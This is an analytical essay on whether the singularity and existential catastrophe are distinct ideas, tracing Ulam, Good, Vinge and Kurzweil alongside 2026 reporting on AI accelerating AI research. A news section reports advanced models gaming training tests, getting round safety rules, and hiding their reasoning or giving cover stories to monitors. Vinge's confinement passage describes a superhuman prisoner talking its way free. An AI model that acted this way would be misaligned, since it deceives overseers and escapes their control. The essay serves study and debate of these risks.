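# The singularity and existential catastrophe: whether two ideas in the AI risk debate are distinct

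## The two terms and the vocabulary around them

The singularity and existential catastrophe are two ideas about where artificial intelligence (AI) may lead. The singularity is a predicted point or period when greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow or foresee. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or in some other way, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. Later sections refine these provisional definitions. People who discuss advanced AI often slide from one idea to the other, which makes it hard to tell whether they mean two different things or are describing the same thing, first with hope and then with fear.

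In November 2026 journalists applied both vocabularies to the same AI systems within three days. On 21 November, in *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reported in the business magazine Fortune that technology executives had begun to say the singularity was under way. Kahn is more cautious than the headline, repeating a description of the term as "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" and allowing that whether the singularity has begun may be a matter of interpretation, but treats the acceleration itself as beyond dispute. The evidence ranges from a surge in one-person companies to mathematics, where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had posted 722 papers in October. An unreleased model had generated the papers, which addressed more than 370 outstanding problems.

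In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at both companies. They described a widening gap between what the best models can do and how well people can control them, and said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. One cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. Models also learn to game the tests, sometimes by getting round safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them.

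Some of these insiders expect a technical fix. Others want the companies to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the internal tests they describe, but two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind.

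The two articles overlap more than their headlines suggest. Mills also cited OpenAI's mathematics, along with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A mathematician at Anthropic obtained that proof with an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears in both articles. In Kahn's, he expects the singularity to be "hugely positive", and in Mills's, he commends a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Mills reports a fear of losing control over AI systems, which could lead to an existential catastrophe but is not itself one.

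### AGI and superintelligence

Present AI systems outdo people at many tasks and fall short at others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, but this definition doesn't specify which people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the bar at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. The paper adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because today's models are. A system therefore fails to count as AGI because of the tasks it does badly.

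A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each surpasses people in only one domain. By their standard, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and would do the work in perhaps a tenth of the time.

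They also restrict the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the experts could always match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

Other writers use a much less demanding definition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence simply as something that surpasses human-level cognition. A system that performed like a human expert in every field at once, but never better, would fall between the two standards. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore still differ widely on when superintelligence will arrive.

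Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, which they partly formalize with the Legg-Hutter score, devised by two of them. The score is an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use it to reason about intelligence, not as a practical test. On this view, AGI and superintelligence are ranges on one scale, far apart but without sharp boundaries. Even a system far along the scale would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, since physics and the theory of computation limit any machine.

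### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve the next ones. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human scientists, automated tests and computers, although the phrase suggests a program that rewrites its own code. The loop requires only that the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next.

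One piece of such a loop is already visible at Anthropic. Whenever the company releases a model, its staff ask the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). People still choose the goal and the measure of success in this exercise.

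Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent evaluation group METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues dispute his assumptions. By August, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

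All of those numbers come from the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessors spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews and estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It looks fairly certain that there is a speed-up, but its size is still unclear.

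Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". The process has therefore begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, although the two do not disagree about any fact. The broad sense is more useful for following the debate, provided that writers add "fully autonomous" when they mean that.

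### Intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is growth in machine intelligence that accelerates through recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and those could do the same.

A loop in which each improvement makes another possible does not guarantee an explosion, because the outcome depends on how large each gain is relative to the last. If each gain is 0.8 times as large as the one before, the gains run 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their total never exceeds five times the first gain. If each is 1.2 times as large, the gains run 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and the total grows without limit for as long as the ratio holds.

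*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the line in a similar place. Better AI makes research more productive, but research also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Growth feeds on itself only where the first effect outweighs the second, so the threshold depends on that balance more than on any particular level of intelligence. The length of each round also matters, because even rapidly growing gains arrive only once a year if each round takes a year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that improvement over a few generations of AI does not show that the improvement will keep compounding. This caution applies to the figures from Anthropic.

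The press uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely. Under that heading, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of autonomous self-improvement, and it could come true without an intelligence explosion if the successor were only slightly better than the model that trained it. Researchers in the field remain divided over whether an explosion is possible at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

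*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) connects these terms with the singularity by treating recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the state in which the process ends. Many writers ignore the distinction. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" interchangeably. Genewein and colleagues list two senses of "singularity". The mathematical sense is growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, and the looser sense is wherever a runaway advance in AI leads.

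### The 2023 statement on extinction

The vocabulary of catastrophe describes what might happen to people. It entered politics on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader of Meta.

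The organisers explained in a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the internet forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving existential risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming eccentric. The public was already worried, and the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future. The statement was new because of its signatories, who included executives asking governments to take seriously the possibility that products like their own could end the human species.

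The sentence does not mention superintelligence, self-improvement or the speed of change. It names an outcome, extinction, without specifying how it would happen, so people with quite different pictures of the future could sign. Extinction is also only one form of existential catastrophe. Such loose wording is common on all sides. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and proponents alike switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk without saying whether they mean different things.

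### What would make two framings distinct

A framing is a choice of what to describe, what to fear or hope for, and what to do. Kahn described the pace of change, wrote of both opportunity and vertigo, and had in mind companies that must rethink how they work. Mills described a gap between power and control, reported dread, and set out options such as ending public releases. The two framings differ in emphasis, but such differences can exist between two descriptions of the same fact, as when a surgeon tells one patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation and tells the next that 10 in 100 die.

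Four tests help separate deep differences from shallow ones. Two claims about a dam above a valley, "the dam will break" and "the valley will flood," can illustrate the tests.

The first test is about meaning. Two terms pass if someone who understands both would take them to be about different things. "Broken dam" and "flood" pass because a broken dam is an event in a structure and a flood is a condition of the land below.

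The second is truth conditions, or what the world must be like for a claim to be true. Two claims have different truth conditions if one can be true while the other is false. Heavy rain can flood the valley while the dam holds, and the dam can break in a drought without flooding the valley, because there is little water behind it. The surgeon's two sentences have the same truth conditions, because no possible set of results makes one true and the other false.

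The third is evidence. Two claims differ if some observation should change our confidence in them by different amounts. A crack in the dam makes both a break and a flood more likely. A new embankment along the river makes a flood less likely but doesn't affect whether the dam will break.

The fourth test is policy, or whether a person who accepts one claim has reason to act differently from a person who accepts the other. For example, a weak dam is a reason to make repairs, while a coming flood is a reason to sound sirens and move people to higher ground. The test concerns the actions that the claims justify, since wording alone can change what people choose. A patient may accept an operation after hearing its survival rate and refuse it after hearing its death rate, even though both rates describe the same risk.

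For AI, the second test is whether a singularity could happen without an existential catastrophe, and a catastrophe without a singularity. The third is whether a finding such as METR's, that AI is speeding up AI research, should change expectations of both equally. The fourth is whether someone who expects a singularity should want the same laws as someone who fears a catastrophe. Two ideas can pass one test and fail another, so whether they are distinct may have no single answer.

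## Vinge's singularity and its predecessors

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the ordinary way. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam seems to have been the first to apply the word to human history, in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

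Ulam wrote only one sentence about the singularity. He didn't date the conversation or mention intelligent machines, and he didn't say whether von Neumann expected it to be good or bad. Elsewhere in the obituary he recalled that von Neumann had thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and had fortunately been wrong. Ulam did not connect this fear with the singularity.

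"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term, which both von Neumann and Ulam knew. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through the positive numbers, and approaches zero as z does so through the negative numbers. If z can be any complex number, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex value, however near to zero z is kept. Nobody knows whether either man had this meaning in mind, but it suits a claim about unpredictability better than a claim about infinite growth.

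### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of a machine that outthinks people has a separate history. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes a 1951 warning by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Turing thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should then expect them to take control.

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism for an "explosive development in science" (Good 1962). He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with the potential of the baby Newton for slightly more money. They could then educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical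 one.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave the intelligence explosion its familiar form, in which a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work designs even better machines. The first such "ultraintelligent" machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

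The proviso about docility is strange because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it must already be cooperative before they know how to make it so. The benefit to humanity depends on this proviso, but the explosion doesn't, since a disobedient machine could design its successors just as well. Without the proviso, the argument makes the explosion sound good by definition. Discussions of AI and the singularity rarely leave Good's argument out, according to an article on the technology site Gizmodo.

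### How Vinge came to the word

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He first called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity on a conference panel in 1982, and published the idea in January 1983 in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls that piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

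The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes from the first printed version of Vinge's idea. Vinge wrote that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history will then pass through a change that nobody can see beyond, much as nobody can see into the middle of a black hole. He was partly describing a problem for novelists, who have to explain why superhuman minds have not already made the world unintelligible if they set a story more than a century ahead. He suggested putting a nuclear war in between, so in this version a catastrophe holds off the singularity.

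### The 1993 argument, step by step

Vinge presented the full argument ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

He began with four routes to superhuman intelligence:

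- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough. But the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a later reprint Vinge added that the fourth does too, indirectly. Having four routes therefore adds much less confidence than if they were independent, because all four might have failed if hardware had stopped improving.

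Vinge based his dates on the same trend, projecting forward the "amazingly steady curve" along which hardware had improved for decades. A friend had teased him that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results in thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

Vinge's forecast depended heavily on the brain's computing power, which nobody knew. He described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every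 two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to make up and a factor of ten billion about 66, which would have put parity near 2058. Vinge conceded that in this last case the singularity might never come. He also didn't assume that powerful hardware would be enough. He expected software development to involve "lots of false starts", so that the software would arrive only after hardware had well surpassed the brain.

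Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because they test a change only by surviving or dying with it. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. By the same reasoning, minds that ran such experiments even faster would outpace humans as humans outpaced other animals.

Vinge then predicted a runaway, in which greater intelligence would create still greater intelligence in a still shorter time. His support for this step, that "there seems no reason why" it should not happen, is thin. As the previous section explained, a loop of improvements explodes only if the gains don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next, and Vinge didn't show that this condition would hold. He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some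 parameters.

Vinge called the event a singularity because people would have to give up their existing models once it arrived, and "a new reality" would take over. Five years later, he clarified the metaphor in an online debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), in which he answered comments from thirteen people. He said he had borrowed the word from physics and mathematical modelling, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

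### Superhuman minds as the essence

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in 1993, but thought von Neumann had been describing ordinary progress, only faster. He wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity."

This difference in definition rests on a causal claim that progress which depends on human minds can go only as fast as human minds can absorb it. Vinge expected that without superhuman intelligence there would be a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Hardware would become very powerful and then level off, because people could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. Here he drew on the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a comfortable golden age. So on Vinge's account, von Neumann's singularity cannot happen without superhuman intelligence. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published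 in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that if nobody makes or becomes something smarter than humans, progress too fast for people to understand "probably isn't going to happen".

Suppose human scientists with excellent but unintelligent tools made discoveries so quickly that no one could keep up. That would be a singularity in the wording Ulam reported, but not in Vinge's. Vinge could still call it a singularity if a superhuman mind changed the world slowly, in ways people found hard to follow, because by 1998 he regarded the steep acceleration as only a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Ray Kurzweil, who later made the word famous, emphasized the acceleration much more.

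### Prevention, confinement and amplification

Vinge thought that if the singularity is possible, it will happen. He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a government that forbids the technology merely ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a good reason to expect unilateral bans to fail, but a weaker reason to expect an enforced agreement among all the competitors to fail. Vinge said that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", but he offered little support for this beyond how tempting the competitive advantage would be.

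Vinge was just as doubtful about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were dangerous, but proposed to confine them with physical barriers or rules and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the captors would give the prisoner over 2,700 years of thinking time, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom.

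This prisoner is only a human who thinks fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would involve a different kind of mind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight, and Vinge suspected that the gap between people and a strongly superhuman mind would be similar.

Vinge also objected to writing rules into the machine's mind. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competition would then favour machines without them. The strength of this objection depends on how much ability the rules would take away, which Vinge did not estimate. If they took away one per cent, many builders might accept the loss.

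Vinge saw no way to stop or contain the singularity, so he looked for a better way to reach it. He considered intelligence amplification, which means using machines to make people more intelligent rather than building a separate mind. He thought this would be easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human case. He often proposed modest projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, connecting artificial limbs directly to nerves, and treating the internet as a combined tool of humans and machines. He had hoped to find this approach clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. Amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and because humans evolved through deadly competition, a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. He was sure only that people should consider these projects, which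 might give them more options.

### The event and its outcome

Vinge argued that the singularity can't be prevented or confined, then asked how bad the world after it could be. He answered, "Well ... pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He pointed to the ways people treat animals. A superhuman civilisation might still use minds of about human ability as components in devices or in the lower workings of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be quite like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. These creatures might be the nearest thing left to humanity. Such a future could count as an existential catastrophe even though something like people had survived.

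The same essay describes a best case in which humans become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are get treated kindly, and lives last as long as the universe allows. Vinge found even this world disturbing, because minds that can merge, copy themselves and grow without limit would no longer be selves in the familiar sense. He thought the new era might be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

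Both futures follow the same singularity, so neither can be part of its definition. Vinge made this explicit in 1998 when he replied to the writer David Brin, who had set out three possible futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, and a retreat to a more traditional society. Vinge placed his singularity in the first category, but added that unfortunately it "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In one scenario he described, two states race to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed will win for good, and they take enormous chances in the final hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". In his scenario, extinction results as much from the race and the haste as from the superintelligence.

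Vinge attached a 1996 essay with a much happier picture to the same set of replies. Bacteria trade genes, so useful adaptations outlast the bacteria that lose out, and when a company fails, its knowledge often passes to others. Vinge imagined superhuman minds competing in this way, with the losers continuing to take part, and wrote that such a world "need not be a cruel world".

Vinge's concept of the singularity comes close to including one loss by definition. He wrote in 1993 that the human era would end, meaning that people would no longer be the most capable minds. Whether that alone would be a catastrophe depends on whether a good human future requires humans to be in charge, which Vinge also left open.

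### Forecasting past the point

If people's models fail at the singularity, it is hard to see how anyone can predict whether extinction or a golden age will follow. Vinge gave his strongest statement of this view in a 1995 interview with the magazine Wired, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Taken literally, this claim rules out every forecast. A person who accepts it can't say that humanity will flourish or die out, or give odds on either. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later became a leading writer on existential risk, argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards one version of it, because nobody can tell what any present action will lead to. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints the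 main critiques from that debate.

Some of Vinge's own remarks assume that people can foresee something about what follows the singularity, contrary to the literal claim that they can't. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which people can't stop but whose starting conditions they can influence. He hoped the transition would take years, because he thought a slow one would be "ever so much safer" than a sudden one. In the 2008 interview he told Orban that a transition lasting about a hundred hours sounded very scary, though most of his friends thought it wildly unlikely.

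Under questioning, Vinge retreated to the milder claim that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He still found the stronger claim intuitive but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. In a follow-up post, *Singularity* (1998), Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but added that "he for some reason still likes to use that word".

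The intuition came from an analogy. People might be as unable to understand superhuman minds as a goldfish is to understand two people recording an interview. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly about minds quite unlike their own. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the discussion, thought that some prediction was possible even in the animal case. A butterfly knows nothing about collectors but flies away from large animals, which often saves it. Moravec had made a different objection when he first heard Vinge use the word "singularity" in 1982. He said that the change would be unintelligible only to those who stayed behind, and that he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

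People can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner at chess can expect to lose to a champion but cannot foresee the champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. This prediction depends on knowing that the champion is trying to win. It would fail if the champion were trying to teach the beginner or politely let the beginner win.

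A forecast of catastrophe or utopia needs a premise about what superhuman minds would aim at, because calling a mind superhuman does not specify its aims. Bostrom offered such a premise in 1998. He argued that people will create these minds, so unless there is a serious mistake, the minds will have their creators' values and will shape the world to match. A pessimist can accept this argument and still think a serious mistake is likely. The two then disagree about how well people can build what they intend, and evidence about that is available before any singularity.

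Vinge's milder claim weakens confident predictions in both directions, since people should hold wider margins of error about a future that is harder to understand. But this is not reassuring, because a risk of extinction means only that extinction has some real chance of happening, and wider margins of error do not rule that out.

Vinge was especially wary of certainty when it was optimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, argued in the 1998 debate that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge said he wanted to agree, but he noticed that many successful ideologies had paired the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

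## Kurzweil's singularity

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to make the singularity famous, and he also changed the idea. He started from rapid technological progress, whereas Vinge started from superhuman minds and came to treat rapid progress as a likely side effect of them. Kurzweil began studying the pace of technology in the 1970s to time his own inventions well, and he gradually expanded his business forecasts into a theory of history.

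### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presented this theory as a rule about evolution, in which he includes technology as well as living things. Each stage produces better tools for building the next, so the stages come faster and faster. For example, engineers use today's computers to design the next generation. Investment also makes the growth rate itself rise, because people invest more in a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful.

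An obvious objection is that nothing grows exponentially forever. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply only until the food runs out. Kurzweil agreed that any single technical approach follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes steep and then levels off. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argued that when one approach levels off, another takes over, so overall growth stays exponential.

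Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. It is impressive that the trend continued through four changes of technology, but this doesn't guarantee that a fifth will come in time to sustain it.

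Kurzweil also gave a simple mathematical model, which assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. These assumptions produce exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, computing power grows faster still, though it never becomes infinite. The model also assumes that a unit of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. His critics later attacked this last assumption.

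Kurzweil extended the law from computing to technical progress in general, which he thought was doubling in speed every decade. If the first decade of this century brought 20 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000, the second would bring 40, and the tenth 10,240. The total for the century is about 20,000 years of progress, a figure he often repeats. This part of the law is much harder to test than the part about computing, because progress in general has no agreed unit like calculations per dollar.

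### The definition and the two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period when technological change will be so rapid, and its impact so deep, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He called this period "neither utopian nor dystopian". He predicted that growth would look almost vertical to people who had not enhanced their minds, but would remain finite.

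Kurzweil gave separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, a forecast he usually states as 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed a machine that passed would have intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. The forecast depended on hardware as powerful as the brain and software that could use it. In 2001, he estimated the brain's power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. For the software, he expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail and to have working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

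The date of the singularity, 2045, comes from a calculation about the whole world's computers:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing per year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Calculations per second added per year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains (10^26) | about equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected a billionfold increase in intelligence. He thought that merely matching humanity's brainpower, which he expected in the early 2030s, would not expand intelligence profoundly enough to count. He didn't explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than a thousand or a trillion.

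The date also depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about 30 doublings. For these to happen between the early 2030s and 2045, computing per dollar must double roughly every five months. If it doubled once a year, as Kurzweil thought it was doing in 2005, it would reach 10^26 in the early 2060s.

These figures measure computing power, not intelligence. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001, writing that sufficient hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". A world could pass his threshold for 2045 while using most of its computers for other purposes, such as making films. The calculation therefore gives a date for the hardware, and the singularity follows only if the software and the changes in human life keep pace.

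### Merging with the machines

Vinge had called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, but the front flap of Kurzweil's book reads, "The merging is the essence of the Singularity". Kurzweil expected billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect its neurons to artificial intelligence. The biological part of a person's mind would stay about as powerful as it is now while the artificial part doubled in power every year, so most of their thinking would eventually be artificial.

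Kurzweil differs from Vinge partly in emphasis. Vinge also gave dates, and he listed close connections between people and computers among his four routes to superhuman intelligence. But Vinge's singularity could happen whether or not people merged with machines, and he expected it to end the human era. Kurzweil believed that civilization would remain human because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". By "human" he meant belonging to a species that tries to go beyond its limits. Two people who foresee the same world of artificial minds could therefore disagree about whether it is the end of humanity or its next stage.

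Vinge's doubts about foresight troubled Kurzweil less, because he expected people to become more intelligent along with their machines, much as Moravec had planned to do. He also thought people could already say something meaningful about life after the singularity. In a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which he said is difficult but not impossible to see past.

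Kurzweil welcomed the singularity. He expected people to live as long as they liked, and nanotechnology to end poverty and clean up pollution. The writer George Gilder called this vision a substitute for lost religious faith, but Kurzweil said he had reached his views by studying technology.

Some people would decline to merge. Kurzweil voices their worries through a character called Molly, who argues with him and with an artificial mind from 2048 in dialogues throughout the book. The artificial mind promises to revere its biological ancestors, and Molly replies that she does not want to be a "revered pet". When Kurzweil compares protecting unenhanced people to preserving the rain forest, she says this is just what she was afraid of. He deserves credit for including the objection, but he never fully answers it. He points out that biological people would use only a tiny share of the available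 matter and energy, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to keep them alive.

### Danger from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Kurzweil is known as an optimist, but his work helped start one of the best-known arguments about technological danger. In 1998 he gave a draft of a book to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The draft alarmed Joy, who wrote an article for Wired arguing that people should give up the most dangerous technologies. In their public debates, Kurzweil often defended Joy's claim that the dangers were real against experts who thought them impossible.

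The 2005 book has a long chapter on three sources of danger, of which genetics is the first to arrive. A small group could engineer a virus that spreads easily, stays hidden for a long time and kills nearly everyone it infects. Kurzweil had left this danger out of his first book in the 1980s because he didn't want to give anyone ideas.

The danger from nanotechnology is a nanobot that copies itself without limit, using living things as raw material. Kurzweil calculated that 130 doublings would consume all life on Earth. At 100 seconds per doubling, that would take about three and a half hours, although he thought the time nanobots needed to travel would extend it to weeks. An attacker could avoid this delay by first secretly spreading a few nanobots everywhere. About fifty more doublings, or ninety minutes, would then consume all life.

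Kurzweil included AI under "robotics", and he called "unfriendly" AI an even more compelling existential risk than nanobots. He expected each new technology to protect people from the one before. Nanobots would destroy engineered viruses, and advanced AI would eventually control hostile nanobots. But no later technology would protect people from AI, and he conceded that there can be "no absolute protection against strong AI".

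Kurzweil's general remedy was to spend heavily on defences and keep them ahead of the threats. He accepted temporary bans on specific kinds of research, but thought giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. For AI, he relied on an open market in which many groups make small improvements and the public accepts or rejects each one. He expected people to build AI into their own bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

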